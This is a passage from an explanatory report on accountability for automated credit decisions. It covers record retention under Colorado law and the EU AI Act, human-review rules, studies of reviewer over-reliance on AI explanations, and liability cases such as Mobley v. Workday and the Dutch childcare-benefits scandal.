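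If a lender refused an application on 15 January 2028, it could delete the logs on 15 July under the AI Act's minimum, and an applicant who complained in September could find them gone. Colorado's three-year period would end on 15 January 2031. But applicants generally have five years to sue under US credit law, so one could sue as late as January 2033.

Six months and three years are only minimums, so the lender can usually satisfy both by keeping records for the longer period. For European applicants, though, a legal duty to keep data justifies doing so under the GDPR only if the duty comes from EU or member state law. The lender can't cite Colorado's three years to justify keeping a file on someone in Vienna, so it needs separate retention schedules.

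Colorado's retention periods can also end at different times for the two companies. The deployer's three years run from the decision, but the developer's run from the date it created the record. If the developer wrote the documentation for a version in January 2027 and the lender used that version until December 2028, the developer could discard the documentation in January 2030. The lender would have to keep its own records until December 2031. The law doesn't expressly require either company to keep a working copy of the model. With only a version number, the lender could identify which model produced the 612 but couldn't check whether the model had worked correctly.

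The lender could adopt this schedule:

| Record | How long to keep it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision file: inputs, score, version, cut-off and staff actions | Five and a half years in the United States; in the EU, until the national deadline for claims has passed | A claim filed on the last day takes time to reach the lender |
| Detailed technical logs | One year | This covers late complaints, and the decision file already holds the score and version |
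| Working copies of the model and letter software, and the list of cut-offs | As long as any decision file that depends on them | Nobody can reproduce a score without them |
| Complaints and reviews | As long as the decision file, or three years after the review if that is later | The new decision may be disputed too |

The lender should also keep files on approved applicants, because it can't compare the groups using refusals alone. After the first year, it could replace names with codes and restrict access to the few people who handle disputes. Article 4a requires it to delete sensitive data from fairness tests sooner. The contract with the developer should give the lender its own copy of each version or arrange for a third party to store one.

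### What counts as human review in Colorado

Rescoring the corrected file makes up for an error in the data. It doesn't help an applicant whose data are correct but whose circumstances the model handles badly, such as someone who missed a payment while in hospital. That applicant needs a human reviewer who can consider more than the score.

Colorado's law defines "meaningful human review" as review by someone the deployer has chosen, with authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must also:

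- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training in how to conduct the review
- not default to the system's output
- have enough information to understand what the system is for, its limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind the output

For the refused applicant, the primary evidence might be a bank statement showing that the payment left their account on time. A reviewer who read only the score and the refusal letter would not meet the definition. The ban on defaulting to the output is much harder to enforce, because a reviewer who thinks carefully and agrees with the system reaches the same result as one who just clicks "confirm".

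The August draft called for a reviewer who, wherever feasible, neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. It also called for protecting the reviewer from pressure by managers. The lender would have to acknowledge a request for review within 10 days and finish the review within 45. AFSA's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026), a comment from an association of consumer lenders, noted that these periods match California's. The lender would also have to give reasons specific to the applicant's evidence, and record who the reviewer was, what evidence they had and the reasons for their decision.

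The law requires the lender to offer a review only as far as is "commercially reasonable". The draft listed factors for judging this, including the review's cost, the harm to the applicant and the company's size. It also put the burden of proof on the company. This lender would struggle to argue that checking one payment costs too much.

### The dispute over the rules

In October, Crenshaw objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the draft's section on human review went further than the statute. Crenshaw summarized the statute as requiring only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. That summary omits two of the conditions that matter most to an applicant, which are that the reviewer must consider the evidence and must not default to the system's output. Crenshaw has a better case against details such as the reviewer's independence, which the statute doesn't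 mention, though the attorney general can write rules to implement the statute.

In July, *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, raised another industry objection, that offering reviews of routine matters would take staff away from people with serious cases. This is a fair reason to exclude trivial decisions, but a loan refusal isn't trivial. If 5% of the 5,480 people the lender refuses asked for a review and each review took an hour, the work would take one employee about seven weeks a year.

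Consumer groups thought the draft was too weak. At the October hearing, Kara Williams of EPIC testified that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment on the October draft by Kerry Thornhill, a master's student. Thornhill asked for records, made at the time, of what the human decision-maker actually considered, and for protection from avoidable harm while a review is pending.

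One example in the August draft supports the consumer groups' concern. A shop uses an automated system to refuse a customer a store card. The reviewer confirms that the system worked and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, then ends the review without looking at the underlying evidence. A lender that followed this example would confirm our applicant's refusal, because the model worked and 612 is below 640. The lender would discover the false entry only if the applicant had specifically disputed it. The example is also hard to reconcile with the statute's requirement to consider the available evidence.

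Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, that the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. Staney adds that they aren't yet final and that a court order in xAI's case has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge rules. The adopted text keeps the 10-day and 45-day limits and the August draft's ban on using AI to assist the review. That ban probably doesn't stop a lender from scoring a corrected file again, since the August draft defined reconsideration as repeating the decision-making process with correct data. The lender should still record the new score and the human review as separate steps.

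The rules also affect how staff should document the original decision. In the passages Staney quotes, the state presumes that a score influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw it before or while deciding. An employer can rebut this presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Evidence that the employer's decision went against the system's output also counts.

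Crenshaw had argued that such a presumption penalises accurate tools, because a careful reviewer will often agree with them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* had earlier suggested looking instead at whether the person could consider other factors and reject the recommendation. But the power to disagree is weak evidence that someone considered disagreeing. An officer who wrote down a view before seeing the score would have much better evidence, even if the score then matched that view.

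### Whether explanations help reviewers

In most experiments, giving reviewers an explanation of the score helps them much less than might be expected to notice when the score is wrong.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing problems from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI suggestions they saw came from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw an explanation that highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

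| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Normal model, no explanation | +2.9 percentage points |
| Normal model with explanation | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 percentage points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 percentage points |

The biased model did far more harm than the normal model did good. Explanations reduced the harm by only about two points, which could easily be due to chance.

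Explanations can make mistakes harder to see. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Participants who could see exactly how the model calculated its prices were better at predicting what it would do, but worse at correcting it when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected that the extra information overloaded these participants.

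Biased outputs are a particular problem because people tend to adopt the bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen job candidates with simulated AI recommendations. People who worked alone, or with an unbiased system, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, people chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time.

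Whether an explanation exposes such a bias seems to depend on which factors it names. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) tested this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Participants guessed people's occupations from short biographies, while an AI suggested answers and highlighted words to explain its suggestions. When the highlighted words were obviously about gender, participants overrode more of the suggestions that fitted gender stereotypes. When the words looked relevant to the job, participants went along with the stereotyped mistakes. Neither kind of explanation helped them tell right suggestions from wrong ones. A lender's reviewer could similarly accept "short credit history" as a good reason to refuse a loan, even if it is mainly a proxy for belonging to group B.

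Two other papers suggest ways to reduce over-reliance on AI. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with AI help. Explanations reduced blind acceptance when checking the explanation was much easier than solving the maze. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to make people think before they accept a suggestion, such as having them decide before they see the AI's answer. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did, although people liked the most effective ones least.

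None of these participants was reviewing a complaint. A reviewer whose applicant writes "I never missed this payment" knows what to check, and should do better than someone looking for unspecified mistakes. The experiments are more worrying for applicants who ask for a review without knowing what went wrong.

### What the reviewer should see

The refusal letter gives the applicant the score, the cut-off and the main factors. The reviewer also needs the applicant's objection and evidence, the source of each disputed entry, and a way to check the entry with that source. They also need the score without the disputed entry, and the lender's rules on when they can make an exception.

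Some of the information a reviewer needs has to come from the developer. The August draft advised developers to include, where appropriate, instructions for finding the main factors behind a particular output. Without them, a reviewer might have only the simplified explanation the applicant received, and couldn't tell whether it was accurate.

Audit findings should also go to reviewers, in a form they can apply to the file they are reviewing. A reviewer who reads "An audit found that this phone company often reports payments as missed when they were only a day late" knows to ask for the payment date, whereas "The model may be biased" is too vague to use. If an audit found that the model underestimates people with short credit histories, the reviewer could ask for other evidence of reliable payment, such as rent receipts.

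The lender should be careful with findings about groups, because some reviewers who know only that group B has a lower approval rate may try to compensate by being more lenient with its members, which could be disparate treatment. It is safer to tell reviewers which input is unreliable and have them check it equally closely for every applicant.

The order in which the reviewer sees the material also matters. The lender could give the reviewer the applicant's evidence first, ask for a provisional view, and only then show the score and explanation. It could also occasionally mix in test files with known errors to see how many the reviewers catch. This would measure how much reviewers defer to the score better than the share of decisions they overturn, which might be low because most of the original decisions were right.

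### Using overturned decisions as evidence

A lender can learn about its system from each overturned refusal, so the reviewer should record the cause, such as a false entry, a fault in the model or an exceptional circumstance, along with the model version. If the cause could have affected other people, the lender should look for them without waiting for them to complain.

The overturned decisions should also be used in the next fairness test, but they are a biased sample of all the errors. Suppose a false entry causes 5% of refusals in each group, which is 150 of the 3,000 refusals in group A and 124 of the 2,480 in group B. Suppose also that 40% of those affected in group A complain successfully but only 25% in group B do, perhaps because more people in group B struggle with the language of the letters.

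| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals caused by a false entry | 150 (5%) | 124 (5%) |
| Overturned after a complaint | 60 (2%) | 31 (1.25%) |
| Never corrected | 90 | 93 |

An analyst who looked only at overturned decisions would conclude that false entries were more common in group A, although the true rates are the same. The complaints would also leave the impact ratio at 0.76, whereas correcting all 274 errors would raise it to 0.78. Part of the remaining gap would therefore come from who complains and not from the model.

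The lender should therefore calculate approval rates twice, before and after reviews. The first calculation tests the scoring system, and the second shows what applicants experienced. The lender should also compare how often each group asks for a review and how often those reviews succeed. If a group rarely asks, it may need clearer letters, and if its requests seldom succeed, the reviewers may be biased. To make these comparisons between ethnic groups in the EU, the lender must meet the conditions of Article 4a.

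Complaints also miss mistaken approvals, because people don't complain about loans they should not have received. A developer that retrained the model only on overturned refusals would train it to approve more people without including any examples of mistaken approvals.

To estimate the total number of errors, the lender could have reviewers check 300 randomly chosen refusals in the same way as disputed ones. If they found 15 errors, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%. This estimate would be too imprecise for comparing the groups, but it would show whether complaints revealed most of the errors or only a few.

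## Assigning responsibility for an error

When the lender overturns a refusal, it knows what went wrong, but that doesn't settle who has to put it right. A phone company may have wrongly recorded the missed payment, but only the lender can grant the loan, and by then the applicant may have lost money. If the applicant borrowed $10,000 elsewhere for a year at 18% interest when the lender would have charged 10%, the refusal cost them about $800.

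The question "Who is responsible?" is clearer when split into four: what caused the error, who could have prevented it, who must put it right, and who must pay for the harm.

### Why one refusal can have four causes

Suppose that a loan officer was supposed to check each refusal, but confirmed this one without opening the file. The model also deducted 43 points for a single missed payment, although the developer later found that 10 points fitted the evidence better. Changing any one of four things would have led to an approval:

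| What changes | Score | Cut-off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 612 | 640 | Refused |
| The phone company records the payment correctly | 655 | 640 | Approved |
| The model deducts 10 points instead of 43 | 645 | 640 | Approved |
| The lender sets the cut-off at 610 | 612 | 610 | Approved |
| The officer checks the payment and has the file rescored | 655 | 640 | Approved |

Each of these is a cause of the refusal, but not necessarily a fault. With a cut-off of 610, the lender would also have approved everyone else who scored between 610 and 639, and some of them would not have repaid. The lender made a mistake only if it had good reason to choose a lower cut-off.

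Who could have prevented the error depends on what each party knew or could have found out at a reasonable cost. The phone company had the original payment record. The lender could have asked all 10,000 applicants for bank statements, but that would have been expensive, and most statements would have revealed no error. Once this applicant complained, the lender had only one payment to check, which would have cost little. The lender could therefore be at fault for ignoring the complaint in September, even if it was blameless for missing the false entry in March.

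Who must correct an error depends mostly on who is able to. The phone company and the credit agency have to correct their own records, and the lender has to decide again even if it did nothing wrong.

Who must pay depends on the law, and it may be nobody. In the United States, consumers generally can't sue a company for reporting a false entry until they have disputed it through the credit agency and the company has failed to investigate properly. If the phone company corrects the entry promptly, the applicant may never recover the $800 from the company.

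### What would reveal each cause

| Cause | Who could have prevented it | Who must put it right | Who may have to pay | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False entry | The phone company, and sometimes the credit agency | Both correct their records; the lender decides again | The phone company or the agency, if it broke data law | An explanation with the entry's date and source, then the original payment record |
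| Flaw in the model | The developer, and the lender if it monitored repayments | The developer corrects the model; the lender rescores the people affected | The developer, the lender or both | A test of predictions against actual repayments, or an audit with access to that data |
| Badly chosen cut-off | The lender | The lender | The lender | The lender's record of why it chose 640, and a test of repayment near the cut-off |
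| Unread review | The lender's managers, and the officer if they had enough time and information | The lender, using a different reviewer | The lender, as the officer's employer | A log of whether the officer opened the file, and test files with known errors |

An explanation is the best way to find the false entry but is much less useful for the other causes. An applicant could learn from a letter that a missed payment lowered their score by 43 points, but they could not tell that 43 was too many. The developer needs thousands of repayment records to find that out.

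A bad cut-off is even harder to detect, because the lender never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. If almost everyone who scored between 640 and 649 repays, the cut-off may be too high. To check, the lender could approve a small random sample of applicants who score between 630 and 639 and see how many repay. It would lose money on some of these loans, but it would have evidence for its choice of cut-off.

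The gap between groups A and B needs a different test, because one false entry can't explain it. The lender could rerun the year's decisions with several cut-offs. If the impact ratio stays near 0.76 from 600 to 680, the choice of 640 isn't the main cause, and the lender should look at the model and its inputs. If the ratio rises to 0.90 at a cut-off of 620, the lender's choice matters a great deal. A court dividing the blame between the lender and its developer would want to see this test.

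### How Colorado divides fault for discrimination

A new Colorado law requires courts to allocate fault between an automated system's developer and its deployer according to their relative fault when someone brings a discrimination claim under state law over a decision the system materially influenced. The law doesn't explain how to calculate the shares.

Suppose a court awards an applicant $50,000 and finds the developer 60% at fault and the lender 40%. The developer owes $30,000 and the lender $20,000. The new law doesn't make either company pay the other's share, although other state law might. If no other law does and the developer is bankrupt, the applicant gets only $20,000.

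A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or agreed to by contract. If the developer sold a model for car loans and the lender used it to screen tenants, only the lender would be liable. This gives developers a reason to describe the intended uses narrowly. But that tactic has limits because any one item on the list meets the condition. A developer whose manual mentions only car loans may still be liable if it advertised the model for any kind of credit.

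The documents that the developer must give the lender therefore also serve as evidence. The lender should bear more of the fault if it ignored a warning in them that the model is unreliable for people with short credit histories, and the developer should bear more if it knew of the problem and didn't disclose it.

Contracts can't undo this division. A clause is void if it makes one company cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts. Software suppliers often have more bargaining power than their customers, so without this rule a developer could make every lender promise to pay for any discrimination the model caused. The rule has an exception for developers that met their documentation duties and whose customer used the system in an unintended way. Companies can still insure themselves. The law firm Lathrop GPM advises businesses to check their existing supplier contracts for clauses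 the law may void.

Neither company can defend itself by arguing that the software made the decision. Connecticut has had a similar rule for employers since 1 October 2026. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, calls it the strictest employer-liability provision in any US state. Colorado's version covers more kinds of decisions but won't take effect until January 2027.

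Colorado's division of fault applies only to discrimination claims, so the applicant with the false entry can't use it unless the error is also part of such a claim.

### Mobley v. Workday

Suppliers of decision-making software usually argue that their customers make the decisions. A California lawsuit over hiring is testing that argument. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's platform from 2017 onwards, and that every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

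Workday replied that federal discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, not software vendors. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), U.S. District Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California agreed that Workday wasn't an employment agency, but ruled that it could be liable as the employers' agent. The relevant laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and an employer can't escape liability by handing a traditional task such as hiring to someone else.

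This doesn't make every software company an agent. The law firm Seyfarth highlights the judge's comparison with spreadsheets and email. Employers don't delegate responsibility to those programs, whereas Workday's tools allegedly reject some candidates and recommend others. The judge dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue. At that stage, she had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true.

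In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for a collective claim about age, which let Mobley invite people in a similar position to join, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. More than 15,000 have joined. Workday argued that the federal age-discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, and HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts agree. The judge rejected this argument, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page records that in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately.

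In June 2026 she also allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment history. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes Workday's reply that its technology looks "only at job qualifications, not protected traits". Even if that is accurate, it doesn't answer the proxy claim, because a system can count employment gaps when judging qualifications and still disadvantage people who have been ill.

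The parties are now disputing whether applicants can sue as a group. On 10 November, Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request to represent potentially millions of applicants and asked the judge to break up the group suing over age discrimination, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

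Workday's arguments show how much these cases depend on records. Workday contends there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people, since each employer chooses whether to switch the features on. It also notes that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged didn't include it. A log of which features scored which applicants would settle the first point, and demographic data would help with the second.

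Workday adds that plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that didn't. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because most job applications end that way whatever software the employer uses. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced at the same employer before and after it turned a feature on.

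Even if Mobley wins, lenders' suppliers won't automatically be liable too. US credit law covers companies that regularly take part in credit decisions, and a developer that only sells a formula could argue that it doesn't take part. A developer that runs the model itself and returns "approve" or "refuse" would find that harder to argue.

### Who takes on the developer's duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act determines who should have tested and documented the system, which can help to establish fault under other laws. The Act itself gives the refused applicant no right to compensation.

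Under Article 25, which applies to credit scoring from December 2027, a deployer takes on the developer's duties if it adapts a general tool to score credit, puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one. A lender that bought a model and resold it to other lenders as "LenderScore" would have these duties even if it had changed only the name, although a contract with the original developer could allocate them differently.

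Choosing a cut-off of 640 probably isn't a substantial modification if the developer expected each lender to choose its own. Retraining the model on the lender's own customer data might be, because the developer's original assessment would no longer describe the model in use. The lender should therefore record every change it makes and ask the developer in writing which changes its assessment covers.

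### Compensation for a refused loan

The applicant's most direct route to compensation in the EU is the GDPR, which covers both financial loss and distress. The applicant has to show that a company broke the GDPR and that the breach caused them harm. The company can escape liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible. In a 2023 case about Austria's postal service, the CJEU ruled that a breach alone isn't enough, but that the harm doesn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. The applicant could therefore claim the $800.

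If several companies took part in the same data processing and share responsibility for the harm, each is liable for all of it. A company that pays in full can then recover the others' shares. If one of the companies goes bankrupt, this rule is better for the applicant than Colorado's. However, the phone company, the credit agency and the lender might each argue that they processed the data separately.

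A claim about the gap between groups would rely on discrimination law. EU rules on equal access to services cover sex and ethnic origin. If a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the company has to prove that it didn't discriminate. Approval rates of 50% and 38% could be among those facts, so a fairness test can help shift the burden of proof to the company.

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, published in 2022, would have made claims for harm caused by AI easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused a system's output. The Commission meant the directive to help people such as job applicants who suffered discrimination. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

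Similar rules survive in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. A claimant doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. But as Chambers' *Defective by Design* explains, they still have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier by requiring the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. A court must presume that the product was defective if:

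- the defendant fails to disclose that evidence
- the claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage

A court must also presume that there was a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, if the claimant shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

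According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, so the date a developer first sells a product helps determine which rules apply.

But the directive doesn't cover a refused loan. It compensates people for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and the loss or corruption of data they didn't use for work. Its preamble states that purely financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination don't create liability by themselves. If a refusal led to diagnosed depression, the applicant could try to claim, but would have to show that the model lacked the safety people are entitled to expect and that this caused the illness. The directive will be far more useful to a patient injured by faulty medical software.

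The presumptions and disclosure rules don't help the people whom credit and hiring systems are most likely to harm. This makes the GDPR's right to an explanation more important, because it may be how an applicant first gets evidence for a claim.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The four questions can have very different answers. Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many to repay childcare benefits. The debts were often tens of thousands of euros, and some families lost their homes.

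This had several causes. From 2013 the authority used a risk model to choose which applications staff would check, and the model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that staff received no reasons for a high score. The authority also applied an all-or-nothing rule, so a family could lose the whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. The country's highest administrative court accepted this rule until October 2019.

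Many people could have prevented the harm. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that ministers, officials, parliament and the courts had all contributed to it. The government resigned in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election two months later and stayed in office. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, because Dutch law largely protects state bodies from prosecution.

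The state had to provide redress and offered each recognised victim at least €30,000. The data-protection authority also fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, and €3.7 million in 2022 for an illegal blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Taxpayers funded both the compensation and the fines. A fine on a public body mostly moves money within the state, so it probably deters less than a fine on a company.

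An earlier explanation would have helped many parents. Some never learned what they had done wrong, and others asked for their files and got pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. A letter stating "We are reclaiming €12,000 because you did not pay €150 of your own contribution" would have shown both the alleged mistake and how harsh the rule was.

An audit of the model would have quickly shown that it used nationality. An auditor with black-box access could have changed the nationality on a test application and watched the risk score rise. But an audit limited to the model would have missed the all-or-nothing rule, which caused much of the financial damage and wasn't part of the software.

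But information alone wouldn't have been enough. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of parents, and one of the authority's own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, warned that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them. The authority didn't follow her advice and continued the practice for another two years. An organisation that receives a critical audit should therefore have to respond by a deadline, and someone outside it should have the power to check that it did.

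### Whether an audit should reduce liability

Companies have a good argument that the law should reward them for audits. The risk that a claimant will use the results against them discourages lenders from testing. If an audit reduced a lender's liability, more lenders would commission one, and some would fix problems before anyone sued.

The danger is that the law would reward weak audits just as much. Suppose a thorough audit costs $80,000 and has a 50% chance of finding a problem that costs $300,000 to fix. A weak audit costs $20,000 and has a 10% chance of finding it. If either audit reduces the lender's expected liability by $200,000, the calculation looks like this:

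| | Thorough audit | Weak audit |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in liability | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of the audit | −$80,000 | −$20,000 |
| Expected cost of fixing the problem | −$150,000 | −$30,000 |
| Expected gain for the lender | −$30,000 | $150,000 |

A lender that cared only about this year's costs would buy the weak audit. The thorough audit might prevent later claims, but the lender would value that less if its audit already protected it from them. Companies usually choose and pay their auditors, so they could easily find a weak one.

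California considered strong legal protection for audited companies and then rejected it. An early version of Senate Bill 813 would have let private organisations certify AI systems, and LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* summary suggests it might have protected developers of certified models in civil lawsuits. By January 2026 the bill proposed a new state commission instead. The California State Assembly described a version in which this commission would write minimum standards and more demanding "advanced" ones. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* analysis lists an organisation called Fathom as the bill's sponsor.

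The governor signed a more modest law on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which drops the commission and gives the work to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency. By 1 January 2028, the agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The companies they assess can pay them at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

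The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary for companies. CIO Dive reports that the governor signed a companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

Under the final text, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's examination of the system under one of the agency's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The company can therefore present its audit in court, and the claimant can argue that the audit was too narrow, too old or badly done. The law also does not make anyone liable solely for failing to comply with a standard.

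This is a sensible compromise, because the value of an audit depends on what caused the error. If the model deducted too many points, a careful audit of that version, completed before the refusal, would be good evidence that the developer had taken reasonable care. But if the cause was a false entry or an unread file, an audit of the model would be irrelevant.

An audit could also be evidence against the lender. If the auditor warned the lender in January that 43 points was too many and the lender kept using the model, the report would help the applicant show that the lender could have prevented the error.

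Courts and lawmakers should also distinguish compensation from penalties. If a court reduced the applicant's $800 because the lender had commissioned an audit, it would be rewarding the lender at the applicant's expense. A regulator that reduced a fine for the same reason would reward the lender without taking anything from the applicant.

### When the auditor makes the mistake

If a poor audit leads a lender to keep using a flawed model, the auditor may share the blame. The lender could sue for breach of contract, although auditors often cap their liability to clients. An applicant who was refused a loan would find it much harder to sue. In *Bily v. Arthur Young*, a 1992 case about financial auditors, California's Supreme Court ruled that people other than the client generally can't sue an auditor for ordinary negligence. They may have a claim if the auditor meant them to rely on the report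 and they did, but few loan applicants could show this because few read an audit before they apply.

SB 813 requires the agency to develop procedures for suspending or removing designated auditors. These procedures must take into account misleading reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. Losing the designation could ruin an auditor's business, but it wouldn't compensate anyone, and the bill doesn't change who can sue.

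The PIP breast implant scandal shows how much an auditor's liability depends on what it is required to do. PIP, a French company, filled implants with industrial silicone, while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. In 2017 the CJEU ruled that a certifier had no general duty to inspect the implants or make surprise visits, but had to act if evidence suggested that the implants might not meet the requirements. Germany's highest civil court then rejected a patient's claim, but a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent.

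AI auditors could face the same dispute. An auditor the lender hired only to compare approval rates shouldn't be liable for missing a false entry. But the auditor would struggle to justify saying nothing if the files it received contained obvious signs of false data, such as the same missed payment on hundreds of accounts on a single day.

Unlimited liability would probably reduce the number of audits. Small non-profit auditors couldn't afford the insurance, and the remaining auditors would charge more and write reports too cautious to be of much use. A better rule would make auditors liable for the checks they say they carried out, up to a limit linked to their fee, with no limit for fraud. This would also encourage them to state exactly what they checked.

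### When the reviewer takes the blame

The last person involved in a bad decision is often the easiest to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A human operator can absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Investigators found that her inattention was a cause, but also criticised Uber's safety culture and its failure to monitor its drivers. The car had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but had not identified her correctly, and Uber disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded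 guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez had a job to do and didn't do it, but the lender's loan officer may have had no realistic chance of doing theirs. The lender refuses 5,480 people a year, or about 22 each working day. If the officer has one hour a day to confirm these refusals, each file gets less than three minutes. Checking a disputed payment might take 20 minutes, so checking one in every file would take more than seven hours. If so, the managers who allowed only one hour are responsible for the lack of checking, because they effectively decided that nobody would do it.

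In most legal systems the lender, as the employer, would have to compensate the applicant for the officer's mistake. But the lender could still dismiss the officer and tell the applicant and the regulator that it had dealt with the cause. It would then have no reason to change the timetable, the model or the screen that shows the score before the evidence.

Before blaming a reviewer, an investigator should find out whether the reviewer had the authority to overrule the score, the information to see that it was wrong and enough time to look. The lender's records should show what each reviewer decided, how many files they handled and how long they had. Managers' instructions matter too, since a reviewer whose boss questions every override will soon stop overriding scores.

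The lender could also give the same file to ten other reviewers under the same conditions. If nine of them notice the false entry, the first officer was probably careless, but if nine miss it, the lender needs to redesign the review, because a replacement officer would probably miss it too.
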